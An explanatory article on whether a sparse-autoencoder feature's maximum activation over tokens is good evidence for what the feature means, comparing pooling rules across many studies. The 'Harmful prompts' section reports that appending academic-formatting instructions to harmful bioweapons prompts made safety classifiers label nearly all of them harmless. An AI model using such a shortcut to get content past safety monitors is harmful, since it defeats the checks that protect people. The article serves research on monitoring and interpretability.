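# Maximum activation over tokens as evidence for what a language-model feature means

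## What is a feature's maximum activation over tokens?

The maximum activation over tokens is the highest value that a language model's feature reaches anywhere in a text. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that researchers try to match to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and a feature has a separate value at each one, so a single page gives hundreds of values. To compare whole texts, researchers usually want one number per text, and many use the largest value.

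Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, rely on a feature's maximum activation over tokens when they decide what the feature means. Whether it is reliable enough for this is disputed, mainly in the case of "reasoning features". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a few words into text that contains no reasoning was often enough to activate these features.

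### Tokens and internal states

Before a language model does anything else with a text, it cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Punctuation marks usually get tokens of their own. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks with the same design. As Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, explain, every block leaves behind one vector per token, typically several thousand numbers long. That vector is the model's internal state at that position. (Many papers call the vector an activation too, which invites confusion with the activation of a feature, a single number.)

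Some models have 30 blocks or fewer and others 80 or more, so researchers have to choose where in the model to look for features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) picked the middle of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there.

The state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Wait, the train leaves at nine", the state at "Wait" has no information about the train, while the state at "nine" can carry information about the whole sentence. A high value at one token may therefore reflect a long stretch of earlier text. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for addition that fires at the end of a function definition in computer code whenever the function adds numbers.

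### From internal state to feature activations

The individual numbers in a model's internal state rarely have a clear meaning on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

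A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network whose purpose is to undo this mixing. It takes the state h at one token and computes a value for each of its features:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The value fᵢ(h) is the activation of feature i at that token. A second step rebuilds the state from the activations, using one direction dᵢ per feature and a constant vector c:

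ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Training has to keep two quantities small at once, and Templeton and colleagues add them into a single loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activation, which encourages the SAE to rebuild each state from few features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

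This training does not specify any concepts. A feature starts out as an index in a long list, and a person or another language model names it later.

Because the SAE works on one state at a time, a text x of n tokens gives n activations for every feature: f(x, 1), f(x, 2), ..., f(x, n). For Google's Gemma 3 models, Ma and colleagues used 64-token passages and SAEs with 16,384 features, which gives more than a million activations per passage. Most of these are zero, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that typically fewer than 1% of features are non-zero on a given input.

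### Five ways to summarise a text

A summary rule turns the n activations of one feature into one number. Take the sentence "Wait, the train leaves at nine." and suppose that it splits into eight tokens, on which two features have these invented activations:

| Token | Wait | , | the | train | leaves | at | nine | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
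| Feature B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The five common rules give:

| Summary rule | Formula | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | maxₜ f(x, t) | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σₜ f(x, t) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | Σₜ f(x, t) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Last-token value | f(x, n) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Share of tokens active | (number of t with f(x, t) > 0) / n | 0.375 | 1 |

The two features have the same mean and the same sum. A's maximum is more than five times B's, but B ranks higher under the last two rules. A's higher maximum depends on the single word "Wait"; without it, A's maximum would be 0.8, below B's. The other seven activations of A could take any values up to 6.0 without changing its maximum.

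Papers often call taking the maximum "max-pooling", a name from older text classifiers. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes networks that slide a window of a few words along a sentence, compute several scores at each position, and keep the highest value of each score. Max-pooling was already the most common choice for text, followed by averaging.

Some papers use the other rules. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), a method for predicting earnings surprises from company conference calls, sums each feature over transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens. *Follow the Features* (2026) relies mainly on the last token to pick training examples, because only the last position has access to the entire sequence. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise, which averages scores over a sliding window and keeps the highest average.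 Those scores come from probes, simple classifiers that read the internal state directly, but the same calculation works for features. With a window of four tokens, feature A would score 1.7 and feature B 1.0, a much smaller gap than the plain maximum gives.

The result depends on whether the SAE is applied before or after summarizing over tokens. Suppose that a feature's value before the ReLU step is 6 at one token and −2 at another. Applying the SAE to each token and then averaging gives (6 + 0)/2 = 3. Averaging the model's two internal states first and then applying the SAE gives 2. Researchers use both orders. In one test, *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) averages the model's states over a passage before looking for concepts. For an SAE feature, the maximum over tokens always means applying the SAE to each token and then taking the maximum.

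Each feature can also reach its maximum at a different token. A list of maxima for a whole document can include one value from the title, another from a comma on page two and a third from the closing line, and it doesn't record which token each value came from.

### Where the maximum enters research

Researchers first encounter the maximum when they name features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe the usual procedure, which is to run the model over a large body of text, collect each feature's top-activating examples, and ask a language model to summarise what they share. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses examples that are 32-token windows centred on the token with the highest activation. The researchers mark the stretch of high activation around that token, convert the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and have one of Google's Gemini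 models write a short description. The peak therefore determines both which passages the describing model receives and where each passage starts and ends.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling a feature from ten random phrases that activate it and ten that do not, rather than from its top examples. A label based only on the top examples may not fit when the feature is weakly active.

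A second use runs in the opposite direction, from a concept to its features. In contrastive selection, researchers collect texts with some property and texts without it, then look for features whose summarised activations differ most between the two groups. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of their collections, some with worked-out reasoning and one of general web text, and took every feature's maximum in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

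d = (mean maximum on reasoning text − mean maximum on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A feature with d = 1 has an average maximum one standard deviation higher on reasoning text than on other text. The 100 highest-ranked features became candidates. As a check, features were also ranked by AUROC, the chance that a random reasoning text has a higher maximum than a random non-reasoning text (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Both statistics use only the feature's maximum on each text, so they can't distinguish a feature that was active throughout a proof from one that responded only to its first word.

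Contrastive selection doesn't require the maximum activation. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well methods recover concepts, selects SAE features by how well their last-token activations separate texts with a concept from texts without it.

The third use is detection, in which a researcher checks new text using a feature that already has a name or a known connection to some property. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to spot harmful prompts about biological weapons. They supplied either the features active at the last token or each feature's maximum across the prompt, and called both options "inherently lossy". Using the maximum gave the classifier roughly 100 times as many active features. Balasubramanian and Feizi's SAE baseline is simpler and scores a concept by the feature's highest activation in the sequence.

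Jiang and colleagues turn each feature's maximum over a document into a yes or a no, which they read as whether the document contains the concept in the feature's label. They count the yeses to compare collections of documents, such as the answers of different chatbots. They then use a language model to check whether the differences they report are really in the texts.

### Fired, contains, means

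Three different claims are in play in all this, and they are easy to run together:

- The feature fired somewhere in this text.
- The text contains the concept.
- The feature means the concept.

The first is about one number, which anyone with the model and the SAE can recompute. This maximum is above zero exactly when the feature was active on at least one token. The second is about the text, and a careful reader could settle it without using the model. The third is about how the feature behaves across all texts, including ones nobody has collected.

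Even the second claim does not always follow from the first. Templeton and colleagues report that nearly all the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are on references to the bridge, but that the feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Someone who treated any activation as a sign of the bridge would conclude that a text about Alcatraz mentions it.

The third claim requires more evidence. Templeton and colleagues looked for specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is reliably present) and influence on behaviour (changing the activation changes the model's output in a fitting way). They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present. Ma and colleagues count a reasoning feature as "genuine" only if it activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stays inactive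 on text that has phrases such as "therefore" but no reasoning, and keeps its activation when someone rewords the reasoning.

Feature A from the invented example shows why the extra conditions matter. Suppose it responds only to the word "wait", and a researcher has called it a reasoning feature because its highest maxima all come from worked solutions to mathematics problems, in which the writer often stops to reconsider. The first two claims are true of every one of those solutions, since the feature fired and the text contains reasoning, but the name is still wrong. More solutions of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because they would also contain both the word and reasoning. Exposing it requires a text that has one without the other, like the sentence about the train.

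A feature can be useful even if its name is wrong. If "wait" is common in reasoning and rare elsewhere, feature A will distinguish reasoning from other text fairly well, and Ma and colleagues accept that such features remain useful for analysis and intervention. Kim and colleagues point out that SAE features come with no ground-truth explanations to check a name against. Some researchers therefore hedge their labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for example, calls labels drawn from top-activating examples "interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

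Ma and colleagues describe a series of earlier studies that found features with much higher activations on reasoning text and interpreted them as encoding reasoning processes. They don't dispute the activations, and their own candidate features also separate reasoning text from other text, but they reject the inference from activation to meaning. In their view, a difference in activation, however large, gives a researcher a hypothesis about what the feature means, and that hypothesis must still hold up on texts chosen to disprove it.

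## Why summarise a text by its strongest token?

Researchers who use the maximum usually defend it in a sentence or two, or not at all. The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper, from January 2026, gave the formula without a reason. The ICML conference version adds that the maximum keeps a feature's most salient activation and is less sensitive to a text's length and to repetition. Other work on language models and older research on classifying images and documents make these arguments more fully.

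### One mention is enough

If a feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, its highest activation in a guidebook shows whether the guidebook mentions the bridge. A single mention is enough to make the maximum high, even if the activations on thousands of other tokens are low.

Multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning, turns this idea into a formal rule. Its training examples are bags of items, and researchers know the label of each bag but not the labels of the items inside. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) gives the standard assumption, where yᵢ is the label of item i and Y is the label of the bag:

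Y = +1 if at least one yᵢ = +1

Y = −1 if every yᵢ = −1

Researchers call the positive items witnesses. Under this assumption, the bag's label is the largest of its item labels, so taking the maximum is the correct way to summarise the bag. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) applies the idea to factual errors in language models' answers. Each answer is a bag of token states, and the error is often in only a small part of the answer.

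Jiang and colleagues' toolkit for analysing collections of text relies on similar reasoning. It uses an SAE with 65,536 features for Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. Jiang and colleagues use the features' maxima to compare collections, look for features that occur together, group similar documents and search for a property. When a reader asked why they chose the maximum over the average, Nick Jiang replied that they cared mainly about the largest extent to which a property exists in a text, and less about its average presence. Jiang also said that they had not thoroughly investigated the alternatives.

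The toolkit does find real properties. Jiang and colleagues tested it on film descriptions from different genres and on chatbot answers that a model had rewritten in 13 tones, so they already knew how the collections differed. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how well the five features with the largest differences matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

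However, these scores are weak evidence for choosing the maximum, because the comparison uses only whether a feature is active in a document. Activations are never negative, so the maximum, mean and sum would all give the same answer. The choice does matter for their search method, which ranks documents by how large the maxima are.

The presence argument is also limited because its rule is exact only for true labels, and a researcher has only activations. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes the risk for slides that researchers cut into image tiles and score one by one. With the maximum, one negative tile with a wrongly high score is enough to produce a false positive for the whole slide. Averaging instead lets many negative tiles overshadow the few positive ones. A token that activates a feature for an unrelated reason is like the negative tile with the wrongly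 high score.

Some properties need more than one item. The survey describes a system that looks for traffic jams in pictures of a road. Every car is a positive item, but a single car is not a traffic jam. The survey groups such cases under the "collective assumption". A mathematical proof may be more like a traffic jam than like a mention of a bridge, because no single word in it is a proof.

The comparison is imperfect, because a token's state carries information about earlier tokens. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", conventional search methods returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that kept repeating itself. A loop takes many words, but a feature can respond to the repetition at one late token. A reasoning feature could in principle work the same way. The maximum alone doesn't show whether a feature responded to the preceding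 argument or only to the current word.

Some researchers choose a rule according to the kind of concept. *CASPER* (2025), a search method for scientific papers, takes the maximum for ordinary vocabulary words and the sum for research concepts. The paper's stated reason is that a concept's relevance often shows in its consistent significance across a document.

### Averaging can hide a rare signal

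If a feature has an activation of 8 on one token of a 64-token passage and zero on the rest, its maximum is 8 and its mean is 8/64 = 0.125. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the same activation would give a mean of about 0.002. Hazenoot and colleagues call this dilution, and add that the maximum avoids it but is more sensitive to outliers.

Dilution is a practical problem for people who monitor chatbots, because a long prompt may contain only a few harmful sentences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that has several scoring functions and uses only the highest score each one gives to any token. The stated purpose is to keep the signal from fading when harmful content fills a small part of a long text. Dilution was also a problem in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), part of a project that trains small models on synthetic stories.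 Averaging over a story's tokens worked poorly there, but a weighting that favours the highest-scoring tokens often relied on just one.

If all texts have 64 tokens and each feature is active on at most one token per text, every mean is the maximum divided by 64. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change Cohen's d or AUROC, so the mean and the maximum would rank the features identically, however small the means are. Averaging does harm when other tokens are also active. For example, a second passage with an activation of 0.2 on every token has a mean of 0.2, higher than the 0.125 of the passage with the clear peak.

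*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) calculates how quickly this problem grows for sequences of L tokens in which a fixed number carry a signal and the rest are noise. For a linear classifier that reads the average to classify perfectly, the signal strength must grow like √L, because averaging divides the signal from one token by L but random noise by only √L. For a model with attention, which can learn to give the right token most of the weight, the required strength grows only like √(log L). Going from 64 tokens to 4,096 multiplies the first requirement by 8 and the second by about 1.4.

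The maximum is simpler than attention, but a similar calculation applies to it. The largest of L independent values of normally distributed noise grows roughly like √(log L), so a signal on one token only has to exceed that. This is a good reason to prefer the maximum to the mean when the evidence is on a few tokens, but the maximum loses most of the evidence when it is spread thinly over many. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features for document search, adds up activations because repeated weaker activations can contain useful evidence that the maximum would discard.

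Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a mathematical argument for applying the maximum to SAE features in particular. They want to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents that a model received. In their simplified model, a feature is active on each token with a small probability, p₁ in unfaithful answers and p₀ in faithful ones. The average of the two probabilities is p̄, the number of tokens is T, and π is the share of answers that are unfaithful. If T × p̄ is far below 1, the maximum provides approximately this many bits of information about whether an answer is faithful:

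I ≈ [π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)] × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

The information is above zero whenever the two probabilities differ, and it grows with the length of the answer. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the maximum can help distinguish relevant features from random noise.

The theorem assumes that T × p̄ is far below 1, which means that most answers have no active token and hardly any have two. The maximum and the sum are equal for any answer with at most one active token, so the theorem supports using the sum just as well. It also assumes that activations are equally large in faithful and unfaithful answers. Under that assumption, whether the feature fired helps distinguish the two kinds of answer, but how strongly it fired does not.

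### Does the maximum ignore length and repetition?

Ma and colleagues are largely right about repetition. If "wait" occurs three times in a passage and has an activation of 6 each time, the sum is 18 and the maximum is still 6. In real text, repetition can also raise the maximum, because the activation can depend on the words before "wait", and each new occurrence is another chance of an unusually high value. But the effect is much smaller than for the sum.

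Taking the maximum ignores repetition, which a researcher may not want. Jiang acknowledged that a different rule would work better for distinguishing short texts in which a property occurs once from long texts in which it occurs repeatedly. Worked solutions to hard problems could easily be long texts of this kind.

The claim about length is weaker. Suppose that each token independently has a probability p of pushing a feature above some threshold. The chance that none of n tokens does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, which means that the chance of the text's maximum exceeding the threshold is

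1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this probability is 6.2% for a text of 64 tokens and 98.3% for one of 4,096. Length alone can produce this difference, because the longer text has more chances. Jiang also gave independence from length as a reason for using the maximum, and the same calculation applies to that reason.

Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the exact percentages will be different. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010) derived the same formula for images in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, and admitted that independence is clearly false for neighbouring parts of a picture too. The direction of the effect is still the same, because extending a text can raise its maximum but never lower it.

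So the maximum is less sensitive to length than the sum, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens. It is more sensitive than the mean, whose expected value in this model does not depend on length.

A difference in text length alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose one text has 4,096 tokens and another has 64, with all activations drawn from the same distribution and no ties. The highest of the 4,160 activations is equally likely to be at any position, so the probability that it is in the longer text is 4,096/4,160, or about 98%. If every reasoning text had 4,096 tokens and every other text had 64, a feature unrelated to reasoning would have an AUROC of about 0.98. The AUROC would be lower for sparse features, because many texts would tie at zero.

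Length also affects how well the maximum detects a real difference. Imagine a feature that exceeds the threshold on 3 tokens in 1,000 in reasoning text and on 1 in 1,000 in other text. The formula gives the share of texts whose maximum is above the threshold:

| Length in tokens | Other text | Reasoning text | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.2% | 17.5% | 11.3 |
| 550 | 42.3% | 80.8% | 38.5 |
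| 4,096 | 98.3% | over 99.9% | 1.7 |

The gap is widest at about 550 tokens and almost disappears in much longer texts, because nearly all of them, of either kind, have at least one token above the threshold. Counting those tokens would still separate the two kinds well at 4,096 tokens, where a reasoning text would have about 12 of them on average and another text about 4. Boureau and colleagues likewise concluded that the maximum is best suited to rarely active features, and that taking it over everything available may not be the best choice. A higher threshold makes p smaller and moves the useful range towards longer texts.

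Ma and colleagues cut the texts in both groups to 64 tokens, so a feature can't get a higher average maximum on reasoning text merely because that text is longer. If they had compared complete solutions with short web pages, some of their candidate features could have ranked highly because of length. The drawback is that 64 tokens of a long solution may include only a step or two of the argument.

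Jiang and colleagues' documents stay below 2,048 tokens but vary in length. Suppose one chatbot writes answers of 400 tokens and another writes answers of 200. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 would appear in 33% of the first chatbot's answers and 18% of the second's. A researcher could mistake this for a difference in style. Jiang and colleagues are partly protected from this mistake because the language model that checks their findings reads the answers themselves.

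### Max-pooling in earlier text models

The name "max-pooling" comes from sliding-window text classifiers, which go back at least to 2011, when Ronan Collobert and colleagues used "max-over-time pooling" in a neural network for text. Yoon Kim used the same method in a well-known sentence classifier in 2014.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, removed the sliding window and took the maximum directly over word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, reasoning that only a few key words usually matter for a prediction. They trained the embeddings on questions and answers from Yahoo, then looked up the five words in the vocabulary with the highest values at each position in the list. One position had "impeachment", "justices" and "neocons" among its top five, and the researchers labelled it politics. Another had only chemistry words, although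 the training data had no chemistry label.

This closely resembles naming an SAE feature from its top-activating examples, except that here the maximum is part of the classifier. For each position, the classifier receives only the highest value in the document, so only the words with the highest values can influence its answer. Each word also has one fixed value per position, whatever the sentence around it. A list of the top words is therefore good evidence about what a position does in this model.

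Training strengthens the connection, because the network adjusts a feature through the token that produced its maximum. Fujikawa and Sato proved a lower bound on how much larger the gradient is than under averaging. Its squared size is at least 100 times larger if every feature is active on a tenth of the tokens and the token with the highest activation also has the longest state vector among the active ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which is about learning to grade individual steps of a solution, points out that giving all the credit to a single item, as the maximum does, can make training unstable and lead to poor results on new data.

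None of this applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to reconstruct the model's state at every token. Its training involves no maximum over the text; the researcher takes the maximum afterwards. The language model doesn't keep only a feature's highest value either, so a weak activation at one token can still influence what the model does there. Fujikawa and Sato make the same distinction between their own features, which learn from labels for whole answers, and the fixed SAE features that Xiong and colleagues use.

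### From finding a concept to naming a feature

The arguments about presence and dilution both assume that the researcher already knows what the feature means and wants to know whether a text contains the concept. They are sound for that purpose if the concept can show up at a single token and false peaks are rare in texts of the length in question. In contrastive selection, however, the researcher is trying to find out what the feature means.

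Multiple-instance learning offers little help with this. According to the 2016 survey, a classifier can label every bag correctly without identifying all the witnesses, as long as it finds one in each positive bag. A feature for the word "therefore" could pick out every proof in a collection and miss all the steps that don't use the word. Jiang's team found a feature misleadingly labelled "black holes" that fired only on the token "black".

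Comparing texts of equal length rules out length as the explanation for a difference in maxima, but the difference could still come from vocabulary, style or subject.

A low maximum is more informative about a feature's meaning than a high one. If a feature's maximum in a text is 0.1, the researcher can rule out a strong response on any token. A mean of 0.1 doesn't rule this out, because it could come from a single large peak. If a supposed reasoning feature has a maximum close to zero on a passage full of reasoning, it is probably mislabelled.

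Ma and colleagues use the maximum this way in one of their tests. They count a reasoning text as a counterexample only if the feature's maximum on it is below 5% of the highest value the feature reached on their original reasoning texts. They count a text without reasoning only if the maximum exceeds 50% of that value, which can happen on a single token. A feature that is active throughout real reasoning but has one stray peak on a text without reasoning would therefore produce a counterexample, even if its mean clearly separated the two texts.

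## Does the maximum detect concepts better than the alternatives?

In published comparisons, the maximum usually detects concepts better than the mean and about as well as the last token. It tends to do worse than methods that use labelled examples to learn which tokens matter. Many of the differences are only 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC, or one or two percentage points in accuracy.

Most of these comparisons give a classifier many summarised values at once and let it learn how to combine them. They measure how much information about a text each summarising rule keeps, not what any one feature means. Of these comparisons, only the AxBench benchmark tests features one at a time.

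### Harmful prompts

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison on SAE features when they built bioweapons classifiers in 2024. They trained linear classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. The features came from the middle layer of an 18-layer model. A second run used Claude 3 Sonnet and an SAE with a million features.

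In the smaller model, the maximum beat the last token on the synthetic sets. Taking the maximum also allowed classifiers built on features to outperform classifiers that read the model's internal state directly. The last token did better on the human-written prompts.

Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, and they called all of this work preliminary. They suggested overfitting as one possible explanation, because taking the maximum gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. If each irrelevant feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating the training prompts well by coincidence, the classifier would rarely find a misleading feature among 50, but it would find about five among 5,000.

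The researchers found one misleading feature. It responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers, and was active in 10–15% of the synthetic prompts, most of them harmless. The classifiers had learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers appended each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 variants, the classifiers labelled almost all of them harmless. Classifiers that read the internal state directly made the same error, so the maximum did not cause the weakness. But it makes this kind of shortcut easy to trigger, since one formatting phrase anywhere in a prompt is enough to raise the feature's maximum.

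### A wider test of SAE features

A single topic is a narrow basis for choosing how to summarize a feature's activations across a text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens, and ran them through Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 SAE features, choosing those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Their main experiments used activations on the last token, but they also tried the mean and the maximum over tokens for a sample of the tasks.

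They compared these classifiers with a stronger alternative that doesn't use an SAE. It is an attention probe, which reads the internal state hₜ at every token and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Training sets both the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and the vector v, which determines what the probe reads from each token. Depending on the weights, the probe can rely almost entirely on one token or average all tokens equally. Training can't change how a fixed rule like the maximum combines tokens.

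The published results cover 46 tasks. These are the AUROCs for a few of them, from an SAE with about 408 active features per token, with the average over all 46:

| Task | SAE, last token | SAE, mean | SAE, maximum | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.674 | 0.735 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Tweets expressing happiness | 0.759 | 0.813 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| The phrase "living room" | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
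| Correct answers to physics questions | 0.854 | 0.656 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 0.807 | 0.658 | 0.742 | 0.844 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

The maximum scored higher than the mean on 39 tasks and lower on one, with six ties. It was close to even with the last token, scoring higher on 21 tasks and lower on 20, with five ties. The attention probe did better than the maximum, scoring higher on 25 tasks and lower on 11, with ten ties.

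The maximum beat the last token about as often as it lost to it, but the gaps on some tasks were large in both directions. The maximum was about ten points ahead at detecting hate speech and happiness, which can show in a word or two anywhere in a message. The last token was six points ahead at detecting whether an answer is correct. No single word in an answer shows this, because it depends on how the answer relates to the question. The last token comes after both, so its state can reflect that relation. The mean did worst on these relational tasks, probably because most of the tokens it averages come before the model has read the whole text.

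Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAEs are useful, and pooling nearly misled them. Their SAE classifiers beat the ordinary baselines on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used the maximum over tokens. The second figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, through the attention probe. Much of the apparent benefit of SAE features had therefore come from looking at more than one token. (They describe a sample of 60 tasks, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks in their results.)

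They suspect that a weak baseline also made the SAE look better than it was in Anthropic's study. The baseline took the maximum of each number in the internal state separately, but those numbers rarely mean anything on their own.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, describe this as a pattern in which promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a good baseline. A reader objected that they had used the same layer of the model for every task, the one that was best on average for the baselines. An SAE needs the concept to be available in a few features at that layer, whereas a baseline can combine many weak clues. This objection matters for comparing SAEs with baselines, but it matters less for comparing the maximum, mean and last token, which all used the same SAE at the same layer.

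### Hallucinations and diluted gradients

Fujikawa and Sato compared the maximum and the mean in detectors of factual errors. They trained a layer of 256 features together with the classifier that uses them, and the two designs differed only in the summary rule. The maximum had the higher AUROC in all 12 combinations of four question sets and three language models. Its average gain over the mean was 1.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the maximum also beat an existing detector that uses only the last token.

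They attribute the gain to the larger gradients that the maximum gives. A feature has activation u(t) = ReLU(W · hₜ) at token t, and its summary enters the final score with weight w. Training adjusts W and w according to the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in them.

1. Under the maximum, only the peak token p matters. The gradient for W is w hₚ, and the gradient for w is the peak activation u(p).
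2. Under the mean, each active token contributes w hₜ / n to the gradient for W, where n is the number of tokens. Inactive tokens contribute nothing.
3. If the feature is active on a share α of the tokens, and no active token has a longer state vector than the peak token, the combined gradient for W is at most α times as long as under the maximum.
4. The gradient for w is the mean activation, which is also at most α times the peak.

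The squared length of the gradient therefore shrinks to at most α² of its size under the maximum. A feature that is active on one token in five loses a factor of at least 25. For a detector with many features, the theorem takes a weighted average:

‖gradient under maximum‖² / ‖gradient under mean‖² ≥ 1 / Σⱼ πⱼ αⱼ² κⱼ²

Here πⱼ is feature j's share of the squared gradient under the maximum. The factor κⱼ corrects for cases where an active token has a longer state vector than the peak token, and is 1 otherwise.

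Because the guarantee depends on an average, features that are active on every token can weaken it greatly. Suppose half the gradient comes from features active on a tenth of the tokens and the other half from features active on every token. With κ = 1, the bound is 1/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1), or about 2. It would be 100 if all the features were active on only a tenth of the tokens.

A larger gradient also doesn't guarantee a better detector. Fujikawa and Sato trained with Adam, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients and so would largely cancel a shrinkage that affected all gradients equally. The measured gain in AUROC is better evidence for the maximum than the theorem is.

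The gain also depends on whether the detector summarises features or the model's internal state. In a separate test, Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum or mean of each number in the internal state first and extracted features afterwards. The maximum then did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 on trivia questions, the maximum's AUROC was 0.880 in this order and 0.937 when feature extraction came first, while the mean's hardly changed (0.913 and 0.911). This is some support for using the maximum on SAE features, which researchers also extract before summarising.

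The answers in the main test averaged only 6 to 35 tokens. On answers with a median of about 740 tokens, the maximum beat the mean for one model (0.783 against 0.759) and tied with it for the other (0.739). Dilution should be worse in long texts, so a larger gain might have been expected. The way the researchers labelled these answers may be one reason it did not appear. They counted a long answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of the names and other entities they checked lacked support, so the label depends on the proportion of errors, and a single error may not change it.

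### How much of a concept a text contains

Hazenoot and colleagues tested the difference between presence and amount more directly. They used sentences from company reports and news articles, 2,000 each for environmental, social and governance content. To recognise this content, they trained linear probes on the internal states of four language models, without an SAE, and tried the last token, the mean and the maximum.

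The maximum gave the best results on social content (92.2%) and governance (86.4%). Only the social result is consistent enough to mean much, because the maximum beat both alternatives in all four models. On environmental content, the best result used the last token (95.1% accuracy), but the maximum reached 95.0% with the same model. The maximum beat the last token on this content in two models and did worse in the other two.

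The last token had an unusual advantage in this study. The researchers wrapped each sentence in a prompt that asked about the concept, and most of the prompts ended with a cue to answer, so the last token usually came just before the model's answer. But using the last token also made the probe more sensitive to the prompt's exact wording. For governance sentences in Qwen-3-8B, accuracy varied across seven versions of the prompt by 3.2 points with the last token, 1.4 with the maximum and 0.6 with the mean.

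They then built ten-sentence paragraphs, varied the number of sentences about the concept from zero to ten, and checked whether a probe's score rose with that number. The maximum had been the most accurate rule for single sentences in six of the 12 combinations of model and topic, but the mean tracked the number of relevant sentences better in five of those six. For governance in Qwen-3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.82 with the mean and 0.61 with the maximum. So a rule that is good at recognising whether a sentence is about governance can be a poor measure of how much of a paragraph is about it.

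The total amount of activation also matters in document search. *Latent Terms* found that adding up SAE activations worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum, though it gives no figures for the gap. The sum may have had an advantage because the paper used BM25, a classic search formula based on how often each word occurs in a document, and a sum of activations resembles such a count more than a maximum does.

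Search performance with these features depends heavily on the scoring formula. Replacing BM25 with a simple product of query and document values lowered the average search score on five test collections from 0.582 to 0.381. SPLADE, an established search method trained with the maximum over tokens, did better with the simple product (0.568) than with BM25 (0.455). A ranking of summary rules under one formula may therefore not hold under another.

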